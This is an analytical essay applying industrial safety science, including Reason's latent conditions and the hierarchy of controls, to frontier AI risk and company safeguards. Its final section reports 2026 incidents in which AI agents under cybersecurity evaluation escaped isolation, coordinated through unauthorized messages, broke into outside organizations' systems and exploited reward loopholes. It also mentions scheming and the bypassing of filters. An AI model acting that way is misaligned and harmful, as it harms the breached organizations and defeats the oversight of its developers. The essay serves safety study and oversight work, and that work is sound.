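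Feakins and colleagues agree that eliminating a hazard comes first but think it may not always be possible for something as complex as frontier AI. When it isn't, developers have to reduce the risk. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The two organizations presented a training method as reducing the risk from over 10 percent to under 1 percent, but this doesn't eliminate the hazard, because the model can still scheme.

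Elimination doesn't have to mean giving up AI altogether. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* suggests restricting a model's uses from the start, which would make its risks easier to predict. For example, a company that sells help with tax returns doesn't need a model that knows virology.

Measures in the middle of the table are easy to rank too high. According to NIOSH, the best engineering controls are part of the original design, need almost no action from users and can't be modified by them. A filter on the company's own servers meets the last two conditions. If the company publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can run the model without the filter.

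Even a filter that users can't remove has to withstand attempts to bypass it. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. A monitor's place in the hierarchy depends on what happens after an alert. A monitor that pauses the model automatically is an engineering control, while one that emails an overworked reviewer is in practice closer to an administrative control, even if the software is identical.

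### Removing dangerous material from training data

Ziosi and colleagues compare data filtering to inherently safe design because filtering acts before a model acquires a dangerous ability. Developers have filtered data for years. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* reports, for example, that OpenAI used teams of people and machines to remove graphic and explicit images from the training data for its image generator, DALL-E.

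An invented example shows why filtering is harder than it sounds. Suppose a developer has a billion documents, and 100,000 of them contain dangerous details about pathogens. A filter removes 99 percent of the dangerous documents and mistakenly removes 1 percent of the harmless ones. This leaves 1,000 dangerous documents in the data and discards about 10 million harmless ones, roughly a hundred for every dangerous one removed.

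The harmless documents the filter removes would probably include a lot of ordinary biology, which looks most like the dangerous kind, and losing them might make the model less useful to a vaccine researcher. The developer could recover many of them by running a slower, more accurate check on the flagged documents, which make up only about 1 percent of the total. But the 1,000 dangerous documents that the first filter missed would stay in the training data.

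Filtering is also difficult in practice because internet text comes in many languages and whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context. The results also vary with what developers want to remove. Ziosi and colleagues cite emerging evidence, including work by Kyle O'Brien and others, that filtering may robustly keep models from gaining knowledge in complex fields such as science and engineering. It seems to work less well against simpler tendencies such as toxicity, possibly because a model needs many specialized facts to be useful in virology but can learn to be insulting from a few examples.

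The alternative is to train on everything and then use machine unlearning, which tries to remove an ability the model already has. Ziosi and colleagues write that existing methods suppress harmful abilities in most situations, but that attackers can easily bring the abilities back through prompts or further training.

Kletz made a similar distinction about fire. Insulation is a passive safeguard, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. The inherently safer choice is a material that doesn't burn. Unlearning is, for now, more like insulation, though it may look like the inherently safer choice. A company that mistakes it for that choice might release a model it would otherwise have held back.

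Even perfect filtering of training data would remove a hazard less completely than emptying a tank does. A plant that has no methyl isocyanate can't leak any, but a model trained without information about a pathogen could still get that information from a scientific paper that a user pastes in or that it finds with a search tool. If the model reasons well, it might use the information effectively. The developer would then also need to control the model's tools and inputs, and these are engineering controls, which rank lower in the hierarchy. Filtering still helps, because the user has to know which paper to look for.

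### Scientist AI and the hazard of agency

Scientist AI, a system without goals that Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2025, would remove a different hazard: the agent, a system that plans and acts to achieve goals. Many scenarios of AI catastrophe involve an agent, which may have reasons to deceive people or gain power because both would help with almost any goal.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* describes the design as having two parts. One forms theories about the world, and the other uses them to answer questions and states how uncertain the answers are. In the long-term plan, developers would train both parts from scratch to approximate Bayesian reasoning, which weights each theory by how well it fits the evidence.

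Suppose the system initially gives equal weight to two theories about a drug. A new trial result is four times as probable under the first theory as under the second, so the weights become 80 and 20 percent. If the drug has a 90 percent chance of helping a patient under the first theory and a 20 percent chance under the second, the system answers 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76 percent. The answer depends on the evidence and the theories, and the system doesn't choose it for its effect on whoever asked.

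Dung and Mai rate the design fairly well but raise several doubts. A sufficiently capable system might develop agency on its own. Even a superintelligent chatbot that lacked agency at first might manipulate people into giving it more tools, and people could misuse it.

Given the pathogen example, misuse is the most pressing of these doubts. A system that answers virology questions accurately and honestly could be very useful to a terrorist, and having no goals of its own wouldn't make it refuse. Scientist AI may be inherently safer against loss of control, but it isn't against misuse. Hendershot makes a similar point about water-based paint, which avoids the fire hazard of solvent-based paint but can grow microbes.

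The proposal also includes using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems, including agents. Companies may accept this version most readily because they could keep their agents. But the Scientist AI would then be an engineering control, so a developer that adopted only this version would add a layer of defense without removing the hazard of agency.

### The ranks of published safeguards

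Most published AI safeguards seem to be in the middle of the hierarchy. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that designing systems without points of hazard is better than controlling the risk, and that AI research and development "under-attend" this approach. This is a judgment rather than a count, but other evidence suggests the same.

Dung and Mai put only one of their seven techniques, Scientist AI, under the heading "safety by design". They chose the seven as examples, so the proportion is only suggestive. Most of the others steer a capable model's behavior without removing its capabilities. Training a model this way changes the model itself, but it works more like a guard than like safe design as long as attackers can get the trained model to misbehave.

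Ziosi and colleagues list nine open problems in reducing AI risk. One concerns training data, three concern the model, three concern the system around it, and two concern information and incident reports that help other people respond. These counts are weak evidence about where the safeguards are, because Ziosi and colleagues warn that a short list may mean researchers haven't explored an area well enough to describe its problems.

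Ziosi and colleagues ranked these levels roughly by expected effectiveness, with data at the top, but their own findings cast some doubt on the order. If filtering training data works for virology but fails for toxicity, a developer can't assume that a data measure works better than a filter on the model's outputs. Chemical engineers also allow for exceptions, and Hendershot writes that their order of reliability holds "usually (but not always)".

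Developers' safety frameworks include elimination through promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous, such as OpenAI's promise to halt at the "Critical" level. But such promises take effect late, when the company has already spent most of the money and has a powerful model that its staff want to use. NIOSH advises considering elimination at the design stage, before anyone has to give up something that exists.

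### When the hazard is the product

AI developers have an obvious reason to avoid the top ranks of the hierarchy, since customers may be paying for the hazardous capability itself. Gasoline is useful because it burns, so a refinery can't sell a version that doesn't. Similarly, an AI agent that can repair a company's software without supervision can probably also damage it.

Chemical engineers reply that a refinery can still become safer. AIChE notes that its designers can keep less gasoline in the process at any time and choose safer equipment and procedures. An AI company could likewise sell a model with advanced biology skills only to vetted laboratories and give everyone else a model without them. Fewer people could then misuse the dangerous model, and fewer copies would need guarding.

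Some dangerous abilities add little to a product's usefulness. The Bhopal plant sold pesticides, and methyl isocyanate was an intermediate used to make them. Similarly, most people who use a chatbot for letters or spreadsheets don't need it to know how to grow a virus. A general-purpose model may have that knowledge only because its developer trained it on nearly everything available, so removing it might cost little in sales. Agency is much more like gasoline, whose flammability makes it both useful and dangerous. Many customers want a model that can act without supervision. The case for elimination is therefore strongest for narrow, specialized knowledge and weakest for general skills such as planning and programming.

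### Other developers and the safety tax

The hierarchy of controls depends on someone being in charge of the workplace. An employer that stops using a toxic solvent protects its own workers, whatever other employers do. An AI developer does not have this control over the danger to the public. Suppose five companies offer models that could help with a biological attack, and one of them removes that ability. An attacker who picks a model at random and gives up if it fails is now 20 percent less likely to get help, but an attacker willing to try all five is almost unaffected because the other four models can still help.

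Restraint by one company can still help if its model is the only one capable enough to be dangerous. Rivals may catch up within a year or two, but governments could use that time to improve their defenses. A law covering every developer in a country would do more, though it wouldn't bind developers elsewhere.

Protective equipment, the bottom rank of the hierarchy, also deserves more credit here than in a factory. Masks and vaccines protect people from a pathogen regardless of which company's model helped create it, or whether any model did, so they don't depend on every developer's cooperation. People still have to use them correctly, which is why NIOSH ranks protective equipment last.

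Competition also makes the safety tax harder to bear. Dung and Mai illustrate the extreme case with a proposal to build only AI systems as capable as those of 2010. Such systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, but many developers would build more capable ones anyway because so many people would benefit from them. Scientist AI faces a milder form of the same problem. Dung and Mai expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and think private companies are unlikely to adopt it because they would fear falling behind. They suggest that publicly funded projects would be under less pressure, and call for political action to make developers more willing and able to bear the tax.

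Safer design can carry a similar tax in the chemical industry. The *Lessons Learned Database* of Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers describes a way to make the pesticide carbaryl without methyl isocyanate, by combining the same ingredients in a different order. This process costs more to run and still uses phosgene, which is also toxic. Kletz reports that many companies drastically reduced their stocks of methyl isocyanate after Bhopal. But according to the National Research Council, a West Virginia plant similar in design to Bhopal's was still storing the chemical in 2009, when its owner, Bayer, promised to cut the amount by 80 percent.

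But safer designs don't always cost more. Kletz points out that smaller stocks need smaller equipment, which is cheaper. His example is Higee, a compact rotating machine that separates liquids and could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment. It worked, but very few companies used it, and even the company that invented it had few in operation.

Kletz blames this mainly on how companies made decisions. Plant managers doubted that rotating equipment would be reliable. Distillation equipment was a small part of a project's cost, so the saving seemed minor compared with the risk of a delay that the project's managers would have to explain. Companies had also reorganized around separate businesses, and some no longer had a central department that could pay for a trial. He calls this "a good example of the effects of organisation on technology".

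The same could happen with data filtering at an AI company. The team running the next training run would bear any delay, while the benefit would go mostly to the public. Even if filtering cost little, that team might sensibly leave it for the next model, and the next team might do the same. Kletz thought the company as a whole should cover the unexpected costs of trying safer equipment. An AI company could likewise pay for filtering from a central budget and postpone the release if filtering took longer than planned.

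## Organizational conditions that weaken several safeguards at once

The way a company divides money and authority affects its willingness to try safer technology, and can also weaken several of its existing safeguards at once. Many of Reason's latent conditions work this way, and an AI developer can have its own versions of them.

### Five conditions at an AI developer

The decisions in the table are invented illustrations.

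| Latent condition | A decision that could create it | Safeguards it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed release date | Executives announce a product before testing ends | Capability tests, filters, alert review |
| An understaffed safety team | A hiring freeze covers safety staff while the number of models grows | Capability tests, monitoring, study of near misses |
| Evaluators without authority | Executives reserve the right to overrule a safety review without giving reasons | Every safeguard that depends on the review |
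| Contracts that deter criticism | Lawyers add a ban on criticism to severance agreements | Internal warnings, outside scrutiny, learning from incidents |
| Unclear responsibility for test environments | A reorganization moves the staff who ran them | Containment, monitoring, emergency shutdown |

In the earlier example of a rushed developer, the schedule raised the failure rates of three layers together. The last two conditions in the table weaken safeguards in less visible ways.

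Suppose a developer tests its AI agents in a closed network that one team built. After a reorganization, the evaluation and infrastructure teams each assume the other now looks after the network. A tester needs a software package, so an engineer opens a connection to an outside server, and nobody closes it. This leaves a hole in the containment. There is also a hole in the monitoring, because the network's alerts still go to the old team's mailbox. When an agent begins probing outside computers, the first person to notice spends an hour finding out who is allowed to shut the network down, and the agent can do real damage in that time.

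Closing the connection, redirecting the alerts and posting a phone number would all help, but the network would keep developing holes until someone took charge of it.

A contract that deters criticism leaves weaknesses in a company's safeguards open for longer. Suppose a new weakness appears every month, and staff normally report it soon enough for the company to fix it within a month. On average, one weakness is open at any time. If a ban on criticism convinces staff that managers don't want to hear about problems, and repairs come to take six months, then an average of six weaknesses are open at any time, probably in several layers, even though the design of the filters and monitors hasn't become worse. Outsiders also learn less, as in the story by Hendrycks and colleagues in which a non-disparagement agreement silences a risk officer who has resigned.

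### Six lessons from past disasters

*Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart, Stuart Geiger and Abigail Jacobs, looks at past disasters for organizational conditions that weaken several safeguards at once. The title refers to the area under the curve, a common measure of a model's accuracy, and to Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which challenged the car industry's habit of blaming crashes on drivers. The paper describes six "unlearned lessons" and gives an AI parallel for each.

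| Lesson | What goes wrong | Disasters | Parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Organizations underestimate risks or scatter knowledge of them among teams | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives | Growth and schedules outweigh safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Company targets reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
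| Permanent rush cultures | People save time by cutting safety margins | Chernobyl, the submarine USS *Scorpion* | Talk of an "AI race"; rapid release cycles |
| No bad news | Staff hide problems, or managers ignore them | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Research on harms has to pass through lawyers and publicists |
| Safe components do not imply safe systems | Parts that work correctly interact badly | Chernobyl, many cybersecurity incidents | Developers leave safety to filters and guard models |
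| Kick the can | Designers pass hard decisions, and the blame, to operators | Uber's self-driving car, Air France 447, Chernobyl | A "human in the loop" takes responsibility for the system's errors |

Some of these cases include causes that other accounts leave out. Hendrycks and colleagues partly blamed Chernobyl on an inadequately prepared night shift. Kroll and colleagues explain that the test took place at night because nearby factories needed the plant's power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas, which delayed the start by many hours. The *Scorpion* sank after the US Navy shortened its overhaul and left out safety-critical work to return it to service sooner.

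Silicon Valley Bank is the most useful case for AI developers because its warning system worked. A test by the bank's risk staff showed that its bonds would lose a dangerous amount of value if interest rates rose. The staff then changed core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. An AI developer could similarly redefine a capability test that its new model had failed. Without anyone changing the safeguards themselves, any that depended on the test result would then stay off.

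The AI column is the least certain part of the table. Kroll and colleagues cite research in which AI practitioners reported that company structures and incentives hindered their work, but they don't measure how common each parallel is or compare developers.

### The charge against existential-risk writing

Kroll and colleagues also accuse people who write about existential risks from AI, such as human extinction, of ignoring the lessons of safety science. They object to the assumption that AI is too new for older ideas about safety to apply, and to a preference for narrow technical solutions. They reject the question of risk "from AI", especially from hypothetical future systems, because they think it distracts from how risk arises in real organizations.

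The charge is wrong as a general description of this literature. Kroll and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and others, but in 2023 Hendrycks and two co-authors devoted a chapter to organizational risks. Kroll and colleagues also cite the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* as an example of technical approaches, but that edition draws on books by Leveson and Dekker, whose work they rely on themselves. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommended research on high-reliability organizations in a paper about human extinction.

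Writers on catastrophic risk knew the literature on organizations, but companies used little of it in the safeguards they adopted. The criticism that organizational conditions have been neglected is much fairer of those safeguards, since developers' frameworks set no thresholds for the condition of the company itself.

Someone can also accept all six lessons without rejecting the study of catastrophic risk. A company that punishes bad news will do so whether the news is about a biased medical model or a model that could help a terrorist. If future models are more dangerous, the same habits will do more harm.

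### How a missed standard becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger launch and described the "normalization of deviance," in which people in an organization depart from a standard, nothing bad happens right away, and they come to see the departure as normal. They can do this without breaking any rules, because the organization's idea of acceptable risk has shifted. This fits Sagan's finding that the officials who approved the launch discussed the cold and followed procedure.

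Suppose an AI company expects its staff to review alerts within an hour. During a busy month they take four hours, and nothing goes wrong. Managers accept four hours for busy months, then for every month. A year later reviews take a day, and anyone who wants to restore the one-hour limit has to justify the expense of preventing a problem the company has never had.

A clean safety record is weak evidence that a company's safeguards are strong. If each release had a 1-in-200 chance of a serious incident even under slow review, the company would still have a 90 percent chance of getting through 20 releases without one. Managers who treat that record as proof may relax several safeguards at once.

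Companies often respond to such problems by trying to improve their safety culture. Kroll and colleagues warn them against treating culture as something they can install, like an operating system. A company might appoint an official critic, for example, but experiments with devil's advocates have found limited effects when the dissent isn't genuine or the team regards it as a formality. A useful critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. The engineers who warned against the Challenger launch lacked that influence.

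Kroll and colleagues therefore put more weight on whether an organization has agreed in advance to treat certain concerns as decisive. Their example is site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Its main tool is an error budget, an agreed allowance for failures. A service with a 99.9 percent availability target may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it uses up that allowance, new features have to wait. Executives can often override the rule, but the discipline deliberately makes this difficult and requires a review afterwards.

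A company has its own reason to keep to an error budget, because outages drive away customers, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on other people. Kroll and colleagues accept that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, outside pressure such as regulation is needed to make the company keep its commitments.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic once made an advance commitment of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which matched levels of capability with required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safety procedures fall behind.

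On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omits this commitment. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as keeping what had worked while making its decisions more transparent and accountable. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports two of the company's reasons: the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for, and if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost quotes a company statement that also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

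Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make an effort only where it wouldn't interfere much with its business plans.

Anthropic's argument concerns the safety of the world. The company could be right that a pause by a careful developer would help careless ones, but dropping the old rule could still weaken its own safeguards. Under that rule, a late safeguard was supposed to delay the model. Without it, the engineers building the safeguard, the testers and the staff who review alerts have less basis for resisting a release date. In Reason's terms, this is a latent condition, a weakness in a particular system's defenses, whether or not the decision was right.

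The company arguably also lost little by dropping the commitment. If Anthropic would have abandoned it as soon as it became expensive, the old policy was a layer with a hidden hole, and people who relied on it were safer once they knew. The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), might also reveal other weaknesses, since it includes a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review of those reports. The reviewers could look for latent conditions if they were able to ask about staffing and deadlines rather than shown only test results.

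By May 26, 2026, about three months after the change, Anthropic listed three more versions of the policy. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes quickly. It also makes normalization of deviance harder to spot, because a company never breaks a rule if it changes the rule before failing to meet it. To tell correction from normalization of deviance, a reader would have to compare each change with what the company was about to release.

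### Measuring latent conditions before an accident

The oil company Shell paid for Tripod, the best-known attempt to develop the general indicators that Reason had called for. Hudson (2014), in *The Human Factor*, says the project began in 1987. Patrick Hudson worked on it with Reason, Willem Wagenaar and Jop Groeneweg, and the Tripod Foundation's *What is Tripod?* describes it as research at the universities of Leiden and Manchester.

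Tripod Delta is the version of Tripod used before an accident. In *Audits, Inspections and Investigations* (Van de Kerckhove, Groeneweg and colleagues, 2011), Groeneweg lists the 11 "general failure types" that the method measures: design, hardware, procedures, error-enforcing conditions (surroundings that make mistakes likely), housekeeping, training, incompatible goals, communication, organization, maintenance management and defenses. Only defenses correspond to the slices in the Swiss cheese drawing, and Groeneweg doesn't consider them a true failure type because they matter only after something has gone wrong. Tripod thus concentrates on the part of Reason's model that the drawing leaves out.

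Employees answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each type. One question is whether they recently went to a meeting only to find it cancelled. Many similar "yes" answers suggest poor communication, though a single one isn't a danger in itself. The questions come from a database of several hundred and don't repeat in consecutive questionnaires, which makes the answers harder to rehearse. Each type gets a score from 0 to 100 relative to the industry. A score of 70 puts the organization among the best 30 percent.

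A relative score can't show whether the whole industry is unsafe, because even the best company could be badly prepared. This would be a serious limitation for AI, which has only a few frontier developers, all under similar competitive pressure.

The evidence that Tripod Delta reduces accidents is limited. TÜV Rheinland's *Winning hearts and minds* reports 30 percent fewer accidents in six months at four Dutch drilling rigs that used the method, at a quarter of the cost of a traditional audit. Accidents at four rigs could fall that much by chance, or because managers adopted the method after an unusually bad period. A convincing test would compare them with similar rigs that didn't use it.

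An AI developer could write its own indicator questions. Some invented examples are:

- In the past three months, did a safety test finish after the decision it was supposed to inform?
- Do you know who can shut down the last test environment you used?
- Has a safety finding delayed a release in the past year?
- Have you seen a colleague raise a safety concern and later regret it?

Existing ratings of AI developers are a more distant equivalent. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, for example, gives outsiders a way to grade the frameworks that companies publish. But a company may be too busy to follow even an excellent framework.

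Van de Kerckhove and colleagues describe the same weakness in many industrial audits, which check only whether a procedure exists. In their example, a company may have instructions for using a fire extinguisher, but it also matters whether workers know where the extinguishers are, understand why the instructions make sense, are willing to follow them and can cope if the fire spreads.

The same questions apply to a whistleblower channel. An outsider can usually find out whether a company has a policy that protects employees who report dangers, but has to ask employees in confidence to learn whether they know about the policy, believe it and see managers act on reports. The embedded evaluators that Dario Amodei proposed could do this if companies let them talk to staff freely.

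Whistleblower channels also provide information, since employees may notice a latent condition long before an outsider could. The number of reports is hard to interpret, however, because a company with none may have no problems or may have employees who are afraid to report them. Kroll and colleagues point to systems in aviation and medicine that protect people who report hazards, and argue that AI needs similar protections so that reporting is safe for the employee and has consequences for the company.

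### Remote causes in firms without accidents

Reason himself came to doubt how far back investigators should look. Larouzee and Le Coze quote his 1997 remark that "the pendulum may have swung too far" toward causes distant from the accident in time and place. Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004), in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, list five concerns about remote causes that he raised at conferences in 2003:

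- They explain little about why a particular accident happened.
- The managers of the system can't control them, and most are hard to change at all.
- They affect many systems at once.
- The more thorough an inquiry is, the more of them it will find.
- They are present in normal times as well as before accidents.

Hudson, who spent years looking for such causes, supports the fourth point. He notes that an industrial accident can easily have more than 100 causes and that funding limits how many an inquiry identifies.

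Young and colleagues apply the objection to a Boeing 747 that ran off a wet runway in Bangkok in 1999. The captain ordered the first officer to abandon the landing. About four seconds later, he continued the landing by pulling back the thrust levers himself without saying anything. Investigators found weaknesses in the airline's procedures and training for waterlogged runways. Young and colleagues think these weaknesses mattered little compared with the captain's sudden reversal, and that the investigators forced the accident to fit Reason's model.

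Their own explanation partly implicates the organization. They suggest that the captain was under stress, almost certainly tired, and perhaps panicking. Fatigue often depends on the rosters managers draw up. But they are right that an investigator could have found poor procedures at many airlines whose aircraft stayed on the runway.

The causes people find for a disaster depend heavily on who investigates it, as Chernobyl shows. Young and colleagues cite it as a disaster in which operators' errors were especially important. Kroll and colleagues cite it as an example of rushed work, of interactions between working parts, and of the habit of blaming operators. Reason conceded that his Swiss cheese model was "irrefutable by standard scientific methods", so investigators can't use it to settle such a disagreement.

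Remote causes also exist in safe firms, but that doesn't prove they are harmless. In 1990 Reason described the causes of disasters as "each one necessary but singly insufficient". A cause that can't produce an accident by itself will often exist where no accident has happened. To judge whether a condition matters, researchers need to compare how often accidents happen with and without it, which they can't do by studying accidents alone.

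Take two invented industries, each with 200 AI releases and 20 serious incidents. In both, 18 of the 20 incidents followed a rushed release.

| | Rushed releases | Incident rate after a rush | Incident rate otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry A | 180 of 200 | 10% (18 of 180) | 10% (2 of 20) |
| Industry B | 78 of 200 | 23% (18 of 78) | 1.6% (2 of 122) |

In either industry, an inquiry into the 20 incidents would find that 90 percent involved rushing. Yet rushing makes no difference in A, while in B it is associated with an incident rate 14 times as high. Studying only the incidents would not reveal this difference. The six lessons of Kroll and colleagues have the same limitation because they come from disasters. Supporting them would require checking how often similar organizations had the same habits but avoided disaster.

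Researchers would also have to record the rush before they knew the outcome, because someone who knows that an incident followed is more likely to remember the preceding weeks as hurried. Young and colleagues similarly recommend that accident inquiries work forward from the circumstances people faced instead of backward from the result.

Even a careful comparison between companies would miss the effects of a condition they all share. If every landlord in a city mounted smoke alarms above the stove, researchers couldn't learn where to put an alarm by comparing homes that had fires with homes that didn't, though moving the alarms would still help. Competition between AI developers may be such a condition. If so, researchers could study its effects only by comparing different periods, or AI with other industries. Staffing and deadlines vary more between companies and from month to month, and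 managers can change them, so Reason's objections apply to them less.

Serious incidents may be too rare for any of these comparisons. An AI developer, unlike a ferry company, can plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests among real ones and record which layers catch them. Suppose a filter misses 25 of 500 planted requests in quiet weeks and 50 of 500 in rushed weeks. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the alert reviewers also miss more in rushed weeks, the developer has evidence that one condition is weakening two safeguards. The planted requests should be equally difficult in both periods, since otherwise the rushed weeks might look worse only because the company was releasing a model that was harder to control. The company's release calendar and staff records already contain most of the other information needed for this test.

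## The 2026 AI agent incidents examined with Reason's two questions

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. Reason asked first how the defenses failed and then why. The reports on these incidents differ in how far they address the second question.

### What happened and who noticed

The largest incident began during routine tests of how well two OpenAI models could attack computers. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities, so it depended heavily on isolating the agents. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents were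 communicating with each other without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the three investigators work at the evaluation organization METR and the third at Redwood Research.

OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives these dates:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw unauthorized communication by an agent and some forbidden internet access.
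- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop.
- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had seriously compromised an internal system. They rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they had found.
- On July 7, the cybersecurity evaluations resumed. Agents reached the internet again the next day.
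- On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- On July 20, after another alert, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Better monitoring can help with the missed signs, but on June 27 people saw a sign, investigated it and let the evaluation continue.

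OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which its models had entered real systems. The systems belonged to three organizations, and the earliest cases dated to April. The models were working in test environments supplied by Irregular, an outside contractor. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

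In the third case, an OpenAI agent gained access on June 18 to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face incident. The company told the government on September 10 by emailing a publicly available address. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

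Some of the delay occurred inside the government. Citing the BBC, Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that the email took several days to reach Australia's cyber security center, and that a minister and then the prime minister heard about it after that. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra, based on officials' emails and texts.

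The Medicare access happened about three weeks after OpenAI's staff first saw agents using the internet without permission. If the two problems shared a cause, a stronger response in May might have prevented both.

### The decisions that the companies name

The table lists the safeguards that failed and what the companies have said about five kinds of earlier decision. The Medicare column is based on press accounts of a parliamentary hearing.

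| | Hugging Face | Anthropic and Irregular | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that failed | Isolation, monitoring, response to alerts | Isolation, checks before testing, live monitoring, review of records | Limits on the agent's reach, timely detection, notice to the victim |
| Staffing | Not named | Human review of training tasks fell behind | Not named |
| Deadlines | Not named, though tests resumed two days after the July 5 discovery | The company produced training tasks faster than it could check them | No legal deadline for telling the victim |
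| Contractor oversight | Not relevant, since OpenAI ran the tests | A "misunderstanding"; neither company caught the open connection | Not relevant |
| Ownership of test environments | Not named as a cause | Both companies could have checked; no word on whose job it was | Not named |
| Escalation | On-call staff let the run continue; leaders didn't know about the agents' communication | Reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about training tasks | Staff treated the breach as a technical matter |

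OpenAI's report explains in great detail how the defenses failed, and it partly explains why. It names several latent conditions. OpenAI had set the limits on its test environments by weighing security against usefulness, based on the threat as it then understood it. Its program for monitoring models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding and mostly left out research work. The test also included tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had not been solved by any model, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorized messages.

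Training created another latent condition. OpenAI found that models had sometimes earned rewards for using tools in ways nobody intended, and that this became more common during one of the main model's training runs.

The scoring may have added to the temptation to cheat. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which draws on Fortune, describes an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. An agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or the scorer caught it cheating, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat. In Reason's terms, such a scoring rule is a latent condition that provokes errors.

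All these explanations cover only the design of the tests and the training. OpenAI doesn't explain what the on-call staff weighed on June 27, whether they had the authority to stop the run, or who decided to resume testing on July 7. It discloses that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the agents' message board, although responders had identified it more than a week earlier. OpenAI's report doesn't explain where the information stopped moving upward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report includes no reasoning by any OpenAI employee. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds significant gaps in the company's monitoring and governance, and says its experts still have broader questions about both.

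OpenAI said it had limited the report to technical lessons and was still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing, so a later report might answer the second question. It also conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Anthropic's July disclosure likewise explains how its defenses failed. Nobody had carefully checked every route to the internet before the tests, nobody was watching the logs live, and neither company had reviewed the records thoroughly enough. But an inquiry into causes would begin by asking why the "misunderstanding" happened. The contract between the two companies might have been vague, or it might have been clear but unread, and each problem would need a different fix.

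A month later, Anthropic went further in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), admitting that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. The company also reports that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the tasks on which models practice, faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems. Even after that, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents.

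This is the closest any of the companies comes to Reason's full explanation, because it connects the pace of production to flawed training, and flawed training to a model that behaves recklessly. Anthropic also tested the link between training and behavior by training a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or made it possible. In simulations, the model attacked systems outside its task, while several of the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that bad training environments can produce this kind of behavior, but not that they caused the incidents in Irregular's environment, where the models had also been told something false about their situation.

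Anthropic's explanation changed between the two posts. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it named both kinds of failure. A company that closed its inquiry after the first account would have fixed its network settings and perhaps left its training unchanged.

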